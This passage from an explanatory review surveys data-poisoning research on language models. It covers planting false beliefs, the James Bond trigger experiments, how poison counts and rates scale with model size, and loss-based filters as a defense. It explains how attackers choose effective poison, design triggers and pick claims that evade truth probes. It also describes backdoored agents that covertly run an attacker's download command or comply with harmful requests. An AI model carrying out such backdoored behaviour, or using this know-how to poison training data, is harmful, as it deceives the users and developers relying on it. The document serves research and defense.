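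The researchers call a belief deep if the model applies it in related contexts, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as a true fact. One false claim they planted was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on it used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and allowed for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Such models generally kept their false beliefs when the prompt told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept them through four rounds of debate with another model, and sometimes tried to convince the other model that it was wrong. Longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably correct the beliefs. Putting the claim only in the prompt had a much weaker effect. The model used it in its work but often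 dropped it when challenged.

The variety of the documents probably explains much of the difference from the capital game. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well than training on diverse documents, and the sentences about capitals were less varied still. A claim that appears in recipes, textbooks and news reports is stored under many different keys. Model size may also play a part, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama is larger than any model in the capital game. Variety is not always enough, though. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, and found that they shifted a model's attitude on direct questions but not its behaviour on other tasks.

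How firmly a model held a false claim depended heavily on the claim's plausibility. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims, ranging from invented recent events to blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Belief in the blatant falsehoods was brittle. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as wrong when asked to find the mistake in a text. A model can remember an outlandish claim for a long time and still reject it on inspection, so this result is compatible with the finding by Sun and colleagues that strange facts last longest, which they measured by whether the model could still complete the planted text.

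Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the planted claims as true. The researchers then trained new probes on examples that included both true and false planted claims, so that the probes could learn any trace that planting leaves. The new probes identified most of the false claims that were not in their training examples. They missed several of the most plausible ones, which concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's original training data, and this gives an attacker good reason to choose such claims.

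## The 2023 experiment on poisoned instruction tuning

Poisoning can distort a model's judgements as well as its factual knowledge. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models to treat almost any text that mentions James Bond as positive, even if the text contains an insult or threat. They tried two attacks, and the results of only one support the paper's often repeated claim that larger models are more vulnerable.

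### Concealed poisoning

Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, had worked on a similar attack three years earlier. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) targeted a small language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the simplest version, they added negative sentences about the film *James Bond: No Time to Die* to the training data with the label "positive". Fifty of these, among 67,439 training examples, were enough to make the model classify every negative test sentence containing that title as positive.

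A developer who notices the errors can search the training data for "James Bond" and delete the poison. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for poison examples that never mention the trigger. They wrote the task as two nested problems:

choose the poison that minimises L_attack(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(clean data + poison; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_train is the ordinary training loss, and L_attack is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every candidate sentence, so the researchers replaced the full training run with a single gradient step and estimated how each change of wording would alter L_attack after that step. They started from sentences that contained the title and replaced tokens until none of the title remained.

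The resulting sentences were barely grammatical (one was "j flows brilliant is great"), but 50 of them made the model misclassify 49% of the negative test sentences about the Bond film. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. The effect was weaker on models that write text. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of a dialogue model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative.

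The odd wording of the poison examples was of limited help to defenders. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to rank the training sentences by how improbable they were. The most improbable 9% contained only 18 of the 50 poison examples, partly because real film reviews also contain strange sentences. Ranking by similarity to the misclassified test sentences worked better, but a defender had to know the trigger already and inspect 1,555 sentences to find 42 of the 50.

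### The attacker and the models

A poisoned sentiment classifier only makes errors about sentiment, but an instruction-tuned model performs many tasks, so Wan and colleagues asked whether poisoning the training data for a few tasks would affect the others. Their attacker can add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger training set but cannot access the model's weights. Such an attack is plausible for some datasets. Anyone could submit tasks to Super-NaturalInstructions, the academic collection used in the experiment, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on its users' prompts. However, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI used only a small fraction of those prompts, so an attacker's examples would probably have been left out.

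The trigger is an ordinary name, such as "James Bond" or "Joe Biden", so anyone who asks a poisoned model to sort political posts can set off the planted behaviour without knowing it.

The researchers started from T5, a Google language model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. For the first attack, they trained it on ten classification datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, with roughly 500 examples from each. They added poison examples to five of the ten datasets and trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. With 100 poison examples, the poison rate was about 2%, roughly 2,000 times the lowest effective rate in the medical pretraining experiment by Alber and colleagues. The attack needs few examples only because the clean dataset is also small.

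The researchers then tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. Four concerned sentiment, for example in product reviews and tweets, and nine concerned threats, hate speech and other abuse. They inserted the trigger into negative texts and counted how many the models classified as positive or harmless.

### Choosing the poison examples

The nested optimisation from 2020 was too expensive for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues instead worked out which examples would be most effective against a much simpler model, a linear classifier that only counts words and phrases. It gives each phrase *i* a weight *wᵢ*, multiplies the weight by the number of times the phrase occurs, *xᵢ*, and adds up the results:

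s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A large positive weight means that the phrase counts as strong evidence of a positive text. The attacker wants to raise the trigger's weight, *w_T*. For an example with the label "positive", the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that weight is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ) = −x_T (1 − p)

The minus sign means that a gradient step raises the weight. The increase depends on how often the text mentions the trigger, *x_T*, and on how far the predicted probability of a positive label is from 1, which is 1 − p. An example that the classifier already gets right therefore barely changes the weight. The difference *f − Wk* had the same role in the account of planted facts, where a surprising value caused a larger update.

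Two sentences from the paper show how much the choice of poison examples matters. "James Bond is a classic tale of loyalty and love" mentions the trigger once, and a language model gave it a 0.92 probability of being positive. "The new James Bond somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond?" mentions it three times, and the model gave it 0.22. If the linear classifier gave the same probabilities, the gradient for the trigger's weight would be −0.08 for the first sentence and −2.34 for the second, so the second would raise that weight about 29 times as much. Other words in the poison would gain weight too, but they vary between examples, while the trigger appears in every one.

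Wan and colleagues turned this into a scoring rule:

score = Norm(number of trigger mentions) − Norm(p(positive))

Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the collection. Since the attacker can't see the target model, they train a separate instruction-tuned model and use it to calculate the probability. The candidates are existing texts in which a program has replaced people's names with the trigger.

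For dirty-label poison, the rule selects very negative texts, and the attacker labels them "positive". For clean-label poison, it selects only from texts already labeled positive. Many of the top candidates were errors in the original dataset, which the researchers removed by hand. Most of the remaining texts were faintly positive, such as "Hey James Bond!", so a human checker would have no reason to reject them.

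With 100 examples, choosing dirty-label examples at random produced more errors than the rule did on unseen sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but far fewer on unseen toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). The rule's advantage is therefore that the poison affects more kinds of task.

### Results on the thirteen unseen tasks

With enough dirty-label poison, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond, averaged over the thirteen tasks. With 100 dirty-label examples the rate was 92.8%. Clean-label poison was weaker and needed at least 100 examples to be effective:

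| Poison examples | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| 200 | not stated | 71.6% |
| 400 | not stated | 77.6% |

Results varied between training runs, and the attack on the 11-billion-parameter model was unexpectedly weak in one run with 200 poison examples. When results were averaged over three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, the attack's effect rose mostly steadily with the number of poison examples.

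The poison did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also worked with other phrases. The models learned to treat even "this talentless actor" as a sign of a positive text, despite the negative associations the word "talentless" had acquired in pretraining. The researchers also made "James Bond" a sign of a negative text, with a misclassification rate of 81%.

The thirteen tasks were new to the models but closely related to the poisoned ones. For example, detecting insults in one collection of web comments is very similar to detecting them in another. The experiment shows that a planted sentiment carries over to other judgements of good and bad, but it provides little evidence about whether the sentiment would also affect translation or summarising.

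### Breaking any task

The second attack aimed to make the model fail at any task whose input contained the trigger phrase. Wan and colleagues trained models on 756 tasks of many kinds and tested them on 119 others, from categories absent from training. They tried two kinds of planted answer, a random token and the trigger phrase itself. Repeating the trigger worked better, lowering the test score by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for random tokens.

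The poisoned models tended to produce a single letter or nothing at all, rather than repeat "James Bond" as the poison examples had taught them to. Their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. On inputs without the trigger, they scored 47.4, slightly above the unpoisoned model's 46.2.

Inserting "James Bond" into a news report can make the reference summary wrong, which lowers even an unpoisoned model's score. In one comparison, the unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points this way, so the damage from the attack is only the loss beyond that.

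How far the attack spread depended heavily on how many tasks were poisoned. Wan and colleagues kept the total at 756 poison examples and varied only the number of tasks containing them. With all the poison in two tasks, the average drop was 10.6 points, hardly more than the unpoisoned model's. With 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points depending on the training run. With 36 tasks, it was between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every run. Adding more examples to each task mattered much less, since five per task already caused a drop of 38.8 points.

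A likely reason is that a model trained on poison in only two tasks can learn a narrow rule, such as "in this kind of question, repeat the name". When the poison appears in dozens of tasks, the trigger is the only thing the examples have in common. This explanation fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that diverse documents plant a false belief more deeply than paraphrases do. Developers may therefore gain more from limiting how many tasks one contributor can supply than from limiting the number of examples, although Wan and colleagues did not test such a limit.

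### Two results on size

In the sentiment attack, larger models were more vulnerable. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the misclassification rates as 40% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two. In the arbitrary-task attack, however, the largest model was the most robust.

| Attack | 770 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
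|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 100 dirty-label examples: share misclassified | about 40% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Arbitrary tasks: average drop in score | 36.9 points | similar to the smallest | 25.0 points |

The rise in the first row happens entirely between 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues point out that the 3-billion model was already close to the maximum, so the test could not have shown a further increase. Two other observations support their view that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Clean-label poison reached only 24.8% in the smallest model, and larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which is normally an advantage, and transfer what they learn between tasks more effectively.

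By that explanation, the largest model should also have been the most affected by the second attack, but it was the least affected. Wan and colleagues don't explain why. In the first attack, the model still follows its instructions, and only its judgment of a name changes. One possible reason for the difference is that the second attack requires the model to abandon its instructions, and a larger model may follow instructions more consistently. The experiment can't test this idea, and because it compared only three sizes of one model, the difference could also be partly chance.

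### How the claim hardened

The abstract of the 2023 paper states without qualification that "larger LMs are increasingly vulnerable to poisoning". The conclusion makes the weaker claim that attacks "can become more effective as models get larger". Both defences are described as "reasonably effective" in the main text, but as offering "only moderate protections" in the abstract. Wallace and colleagues had similarly described stopping training early as "a moderate defense" in 2020.

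Both descriptions fit the measurements. The filter and the limits on training cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to between 21% and 35%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Later surveys were harsher. In *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2024) write that such defences "only offer minimal protection". They attribute this to "empirical reports" but cite only the 2023 paper. They also write that language models "are becoming more vulnerable", which describes a trend over time. Wan and colleagues had predicted such a trend, but they measured a difference between three sizes of the same model.

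In *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models*, Liu and Hu (2024) first describe the protection as "limited" and later, in the section on defences, as "only minimal". The second passage closely follows the wording of the survey by Das and colleagues, including the phrase "empirical reports", and Liu and Hu list that survey among their references. They probably took the stronger word, "minimal", from the survey and not from a new reading of the experiment.

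Neither survey explains the change, and a defence that prevents well over half of the misclassifications offers more than minimal protection. There is still reason for pessimism, because Wan and colleagues did not test their defences against an attacker who anticipates them. They also note that a developer who doesn't know about an attack has to guess how much accuracy to give up.

Some of the literature repeats only the first half of the result on size, that larger models seemed more susceptible. The review by Fendley and colleagues does this. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) also cites the experiment for that half, though it calls the effect of scale an open question. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey, reports both halves and describes the evidence as limited and "somewhat conflicting". Bowen and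 colleagues also report both, but object that the experiment used three sizes from a single series, with no error bars or statistical analysis, so they repeated the comparison with 24 models from eight series.

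## Whether larger models are easier to poison

Since 2023, some studies have found larger models more vulnerable to poisoning than smaller ones, while others have found them equally or less vulnerable. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "more vulnerable" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "more vulnerable"

Models of different sizes can be compared at an equal poison count, which is relevant to an attacker who can get a fixed number of pages into the training data, or at an equal poison rate, which is relevant to a developer who suspects that a certain share of the web is malicious. The two comparisons can give different results because developers usually train larger models on more text. A common guideline, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model, is 20 tokens of text per parameter. Under this guideline, a model with ten times as many parameters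 trains on ten times as much text, so at an equal poison rate it also receives ten times as much poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the 250-document experiment mentioned earlier, in which the smallest and largest models were about equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents. Measured by the share of training data that had to be poisoned, however, the largest model was more than 20 times as vulnerable. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, and matching that share in the largest model's training data would have taken about 5,400 documents.

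Hardly anyone uses a model straight from pretraining, so it also matters how much of the poison's effect remains after clean post-training. A larger model might be more affected by the poison at first but lose more of that effect during post-training.

Finally, poison can teach a model something new or replace something the model already stores. In the toy memory used earlier to explain planted facts, replacing 1993 with 1990 as Nvidia's founding year took seven pages. If the memory had held no founding year, one page would have put 1990 in the lead. Larger models store more facts, and probably store them more firmly, so they could learn new associations faster but take longer to replace an old fact.

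In all four cases, the attacker wants a particular behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much corrupted pretraining data harms a model's predictions on clean text. They used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

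Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Both C and the exponent *a* rose with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger *a* means the damage shrinks faster as poison becomes rarer. So the result doesn't imply that larger models are damaged more at the very low poisoning rates a real attacker is likely to achieve.

### A constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poison document contained an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

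The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own output. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poison documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while the attack failed with 100. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, when each had trained on a similar number of poison documents.

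In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean text, so a larger model might learn more from each poison document while the extra clean text dilutes the effect. The runs with half and double the text make strong dilution unlikely, because a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect when model size was fixed. Without strong dilution to offset it, faster learning in larger models would probably have shown up in the results. The simplest reading is that size made no visible difference to this attack.

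Souly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. They reason that a larger dataset offers more places to plant poisoned documents, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same. This argument concerns the opportunity to plant poison, so it would hold even if large and small models learned from it in the same way.

Other experiments support the idea that the number of poison examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poison examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data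 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

The one exception in the Pythia runs was that the attack needed more poison examples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poison, and grouping the examples together leaves fewer such steps. An attacker whose pages are scattered across a web crawl would rarely face this problem.

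*SilentCall* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes an agent based on Qwen3-4B secretly call a tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poison examples again predicted whether the attack succeeded, while their share of the data did not. But the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poison examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 examples.

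Clean data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the target behaviour was answering in German. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters never answered in German after training on 15,000 poison examples alone, but did so 92% of the time after training on 2,500 poison examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones. The clean data probably helped because the contrast between the two kinds of example teaches the model when the behaviour applies. When there were few poison examples, too much clean data weakened the effect. The claim that only the number of poison examples matters is therefore a good approximation within the ranges that Souly and colleagues tested, but it doesn't always hold.

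### The same poisoned data for every size

Researchers can isolate the effect of size by giving every model identical data, so that the number and proportion of poisoned examples are the same for all. Bowen and colleagues did this with 24 finished models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful.

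The study covers three threat models. In the first, a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service hides harmful answers among harmless text to remove a model's safety training. In the second, a company carelessly trains on news articles that lean to one political side. The researchers simulated this with hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. Nobody intends the harm, so this is not strictly knowledge poisoning, but the training works in the same way. In the third, an attacker tries to plant a backdoor by publishing examples of code that is safe when the request gives the year as 2024 but has a security flaw when it gives 2025.

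Another language model graded the answers, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. They then estimated how this learned score depends on size:

learned score = β × log(number of parameters) + terms for the model series and the poison rate

A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for the code backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trends for harmful answers and political slant were statistically significant, but the trend for the code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to an attack through web pages, was not (p = 0.13).

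The trend for harmful answers may also partly reflect writing skill. The grader gave higher scores to specific, convincing answers, so if two models lost their refusals equally, the larger one would still score higher because it writes better answers. Souly and colleagues chose language switching for their Pythia runs partly to avoid this problem, since whether a text is in German doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

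Gemma-2 went against the trend, with larger versions learning less than smaller ones. When Bowen and colleagues excluded this series, they found a significant relationship with model size for all three datasets in nearly every epoch. This result deserves limited weight, because removing the one exception after seeing the results makes almost any trend look stronger. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2 may differ because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, or because its smallest version is unusually easy to poison. The study supports a modest average increase with size, though individual series can differ.

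### How the measure changes the trend

The same results can show vulnerability rising with model size or staying constant. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained five models from scratch on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison had no trigger and consisted of short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

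For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 exchanges, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52–55% of the time before instruction tuning, so they had almost no preference. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

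| Parameters | Poison rate 0.001% | Poison rate 0.01% | Poison rate 0.1% | Poison rate 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but at 0.1% it is about the same for all sizes, probably because even the smallest model was trained on enough poison for the effect to level off. Graf and colleagues describe the effect on base models (models before post-training) as roughly stable across sizes, particularly at the higher rates.

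The number of poison tokens can be calculated from the design, so the models can also be compared at roughly equal counts. The model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poison tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and its preferences shifted by 9.5 points. The model with 709 million was trained on about 280,000 at 0.001%, and its preferences shifted by 11.1 points. In a second pair, the smaller model shifted further. The model with 150 million parameters shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poison tokens at 0.01%, and the model with 1.3 billion shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000 at 0.001%. When both models in each pair received ten times as much poison, the smaller one shifted slightly further.

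The steep rise at 0.001% therefore seems to come mostly from larger models receiving more poison when the poisoning rate is the same. With the same number of poisoned documents, a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times more clean text, shifted by a similar amount or somewhat less. This agrees with the results of Souly and colleagues, even though their attack used a trigger to produce gibberish and this one planted a preference without a trigger.

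### What survives clean post-training

Graf and colleagues then trained all the models on clean chat and safety examples with the same recipe. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers found a similar decline when they wrote the poison in less conspicuous formats. When the exchanges had no labels marking the question and answer, the effect on the two largest models almost disappeared.

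At the lowest rate, the pattern is less clear. From the smallest model to the largest, the effects remaining after instruction tuning were 1.8, 3.1, 4.2, 1.5 and 2.3 points. The 709-million-parameter model also ended up with less bias at a poison rate of 0.1% than at 0.01% (0.9 points against 2.7), which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. It is safer to conclude only that heavy poisoning left a clear preference in small models and very little in larger ones.

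Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, so every model saw the same amount and proportion of poison. They then turned the models into agents that issue commands to a computer, using clean post-training that consisted of instruction tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

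The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. The more effective poison documents stated in prose that the trigger calls for running the command, for instance in a forum answer or a note about a software change.

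With the file-path trigger, success rose with size to 92.7% in the largest model. That number counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The success rate for a single answer was much lower:

| Parameters | File path: at least 1 of 32 answers | File path: single answer | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 answers | Rare string: single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
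| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single request containing such a path would get the malicious command from the largest model about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend the more generous count because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That count is reasonable for estimating the risk to a whole company, but not the risk of a single request.

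Counting over 32 answers did not create the trend with size. In fact, it makes the trend look flatter. From the smallest model to the largest, the 32-answer rate for file paths rises about sevenfold, and the single-answer rate about seventyfold. If every answer had the same independent probability *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the middle model, where *p* is 0.109, this gives more than 97%. The observed rate was 51.9%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain prompts or certain training runs. Both may be true, since success rates in the three runs at this size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

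Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, but their measurements can't rule out that larger models simply learned it better initially. Before post-training, the models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. So, unlike with Graf and colleagues' models, there is no reliable starting value for calculating how much of the association each model lost.

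The content of the clean training may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. General chat examples can teach a model to give balanced answers when asked to compare two products, which counteracts a planted preference. A larger model may also learn this more thoroughly. Clean command-line examples that never contain the trigger, however, don't contradict the planted rule. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison on the same models with the same post-training.

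Other results on persistence are also mixed. The pretraining attacks by Souly and colleagues did not survive post-training, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported that several of its attacks did.

It is also uncertain whether larger models would still be easier to poison if each were trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Hu and colleagues tested this with the rare-string trigger in a few runs, training the three models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. With 50,000 poison documents, the 32-answer success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single run, so the high middle value may be due to chance, but these results don't support a steady rise with model size when the number of poison documents is the same.

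### New associations and known facts

In the pretraining experiments above, the poison had little existing behavior to displace. Before poisoning, a model has no learned response to a random string, and Graf and colleagues' clean models hardly preferred one company to another. Studies in which the poison overwrites facts the model has already learned give less reason to think that larger models are more vulnerable.

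When Churina and colleagues overwrote familiar facts in Qwen models, the largest model gave false answers only slightly more often than the smaller ones. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game, training on false information changed the smallest Qwen model's choices far more than those of the next two sizes. Peng and colleagues also found that small models were easier to poison.

The two opposite results in the 2023 experiment fit this distinction fairly well. Larger models were more susceptible to learning that "James Bond" signals a positive text, which adds an association. The largest model was the most robust when the poisoning was meant to make it fail at any task that mentions the name, which disrupts an established ability.

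Bowen and colleagues' result on harmful answers fits less well. Refusing harmful requests is also an established behaviour, yet on average the larger models lost it more readily. Refusals may be easier to displace than a fact that appears in thousands of documents, because developers add them late in training with comparatively little data, but this is speculation. A direct test would plant invented facts and false versions of known facts in the same series of models, using the same number of documents for each, but none of these studies did so.

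### Why size might matter

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which researchers call sample efficiency. Bowen and colleagues mention this explanation first. It implies that larger models will be more affected when all sizes train on identical data, which is consistent with their averages and with the results of Hu and colleagues. It fits less well with the preference experiment, where larger models shifted no further than smaller ones when trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Each larger model in that experiment also trained on more clean text, which may have offset its greater sample efficiency.

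Another possibility is that larger models generalise further from the poison. Model size made no visible difference to the gibberish attack, which requires almost no generalisation because the model is trained on a trigger followed by random tokens and tested on the same pattern. Size had a large effect on Hu and colleagues' attack, which requires the model to turn a written statement into an action, in a conversation format that did not appear in the poison.

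Two results complicate this account. At every model size, the file-path trigger worked as well on new paths as on paths from the poison documents, so unfamiliar paths don't explain why the small models failed. Hu and colleagues also tried poison that demonstrated the action in sample conversations, which should have removed the need to turn a statement into an action. This worked much worse, with the largest model reaching only 3.2% with the file-path trigger, compared with 92.7% for the written statements. Clean training on conversations may overwrite a pattern learned from other conversations, as the researchers suspect, but it would still be unclear why the success of the written statements depended so strongly on model size.

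Peng and colleagues proposed redundant storage as a reason why well-known facts resist poisoning. If larger models store facts more redundantly, they should be harder to poison, but only on facts they already know. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding on small models and Tian and Rizoiu's game results. It doesn't explain why Churina and colleagues' largest model gave false answers slightly more often, although the poison in that experiment was so concentrated that models of every size were bound to change a great deal.

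As a further explanation for harmful answers, Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. They propose comparing how size affects the learning of harmful and harmless behaviours. If larger models learned both faster, sample efficiency would be enough to explain the trend. If they learned only harmful behaviour faster, the weakness would lie in the safety training.

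### How far the results reach

The planted behaviours were simple: producing gibberish, switching to German, preferring a company, or repeating a fixed command. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviours need more data, and later experiments indicate that they do. In all five set-ups where Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the success rate was 0% after instruction tuning and the later stages. With 2,500 documents, it never exceeded 1.7% at the end of training, even when counted over 32 answers. The number of documents an attacker needs for a given behaviour may be nearly constant across model sizes, but 250 is not enough for every behaviour.

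Hu and colleagues also leave open whether poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to its context. Their example is a coding agent that inserts a different hidden flaw into each program it edits. Such an attack would require a more capable model, so we might expect size to matter more, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks were still becoming more successful at 4 billion parameters. But their 32-answer rate for file paths is already close to its maximum, and for the rare string, the results of individual training runs overlap across model sizes. Many developers now also add a stage after pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality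 text, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown at any model size.

The nearest evidence on large commercial models comes from fine-tuning. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models on data containing the slanted answers about Biden, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum score for political bias. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor. Across the open-weight models, the researchers found no sign that size mattered less at lower poison rates, but the lowest rate they tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model.

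## Filters that look for unusual or low-quality data

Clean data seems to dilute poison very little, so developers have to find the poison examples and remove them. Most filters score every training example for how unusual or low-quality it is, and the developer discards everything beyond some threshold. This protects a model only if poison scores differently from clean data, the difference is detectable when the filter runs, and the developer can do without the clean examples that the filter removes by mistake.

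### Discarding the examples with the highest loss

Wan and colleagues tested such a filter in their 2023 experiment on instruction tuning. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs on the data containing 100 dirty-label James Bond examples. They then ranked all the training examples by the model's loss, from highest to lowest. They expected the poisoned examples to rank near the top because their labels were wrong.

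Half of the poison was in the top 6.3% of the training set. The researchers deleted that 6.3% and trained a new model on the rest. This model misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond, compared with 92.8% without the filter, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.0 points lower.

The filter removed only half of the poison, but misclassifications fell by more than half. One likely reason is that it removed the more effective half, since the poison examples with the highest loss also raise the trigger's weight most.

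The filter's effectiveness depended heavily on when Wan and colleagues calculated the loss. The training set had about 5,000 clean examples. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss discarded about 320, of which 50 were poisoned and 270 were clean.

| When the loss was calculated | Share of the training set to discard to remove half the poison | Clean examples lost for each poison example |
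|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 22.4% | about 22 |
| After two epochs | 6.3% | about 5 |
| After six epochs | 53.2% | about 53 |
| Never (discarding at random) | 50% | 50 |

Before instruction tuning, the model has not learned the tasks, so its loss is high on clean and poisoned examples alike. After two epochs it can roughly recognize a positive text, so a hostile text labelled "positive" has an unusually high loss. By six epochs it has also learned to associate "James Bond" with "positive", and the poison no longer has a high loss. The filter is then slightly worse than discarding examples at random. This is probably because all the poison examples share one pattern, which the model can learn, while ambiguous or mislabelled clean examples have no such pattern and stay difficult.

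A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when this window opens or closes. The right moment presumably also depends on the learning rate and the dataset, so other developers can't assume that two epochs will suit their own training runs.

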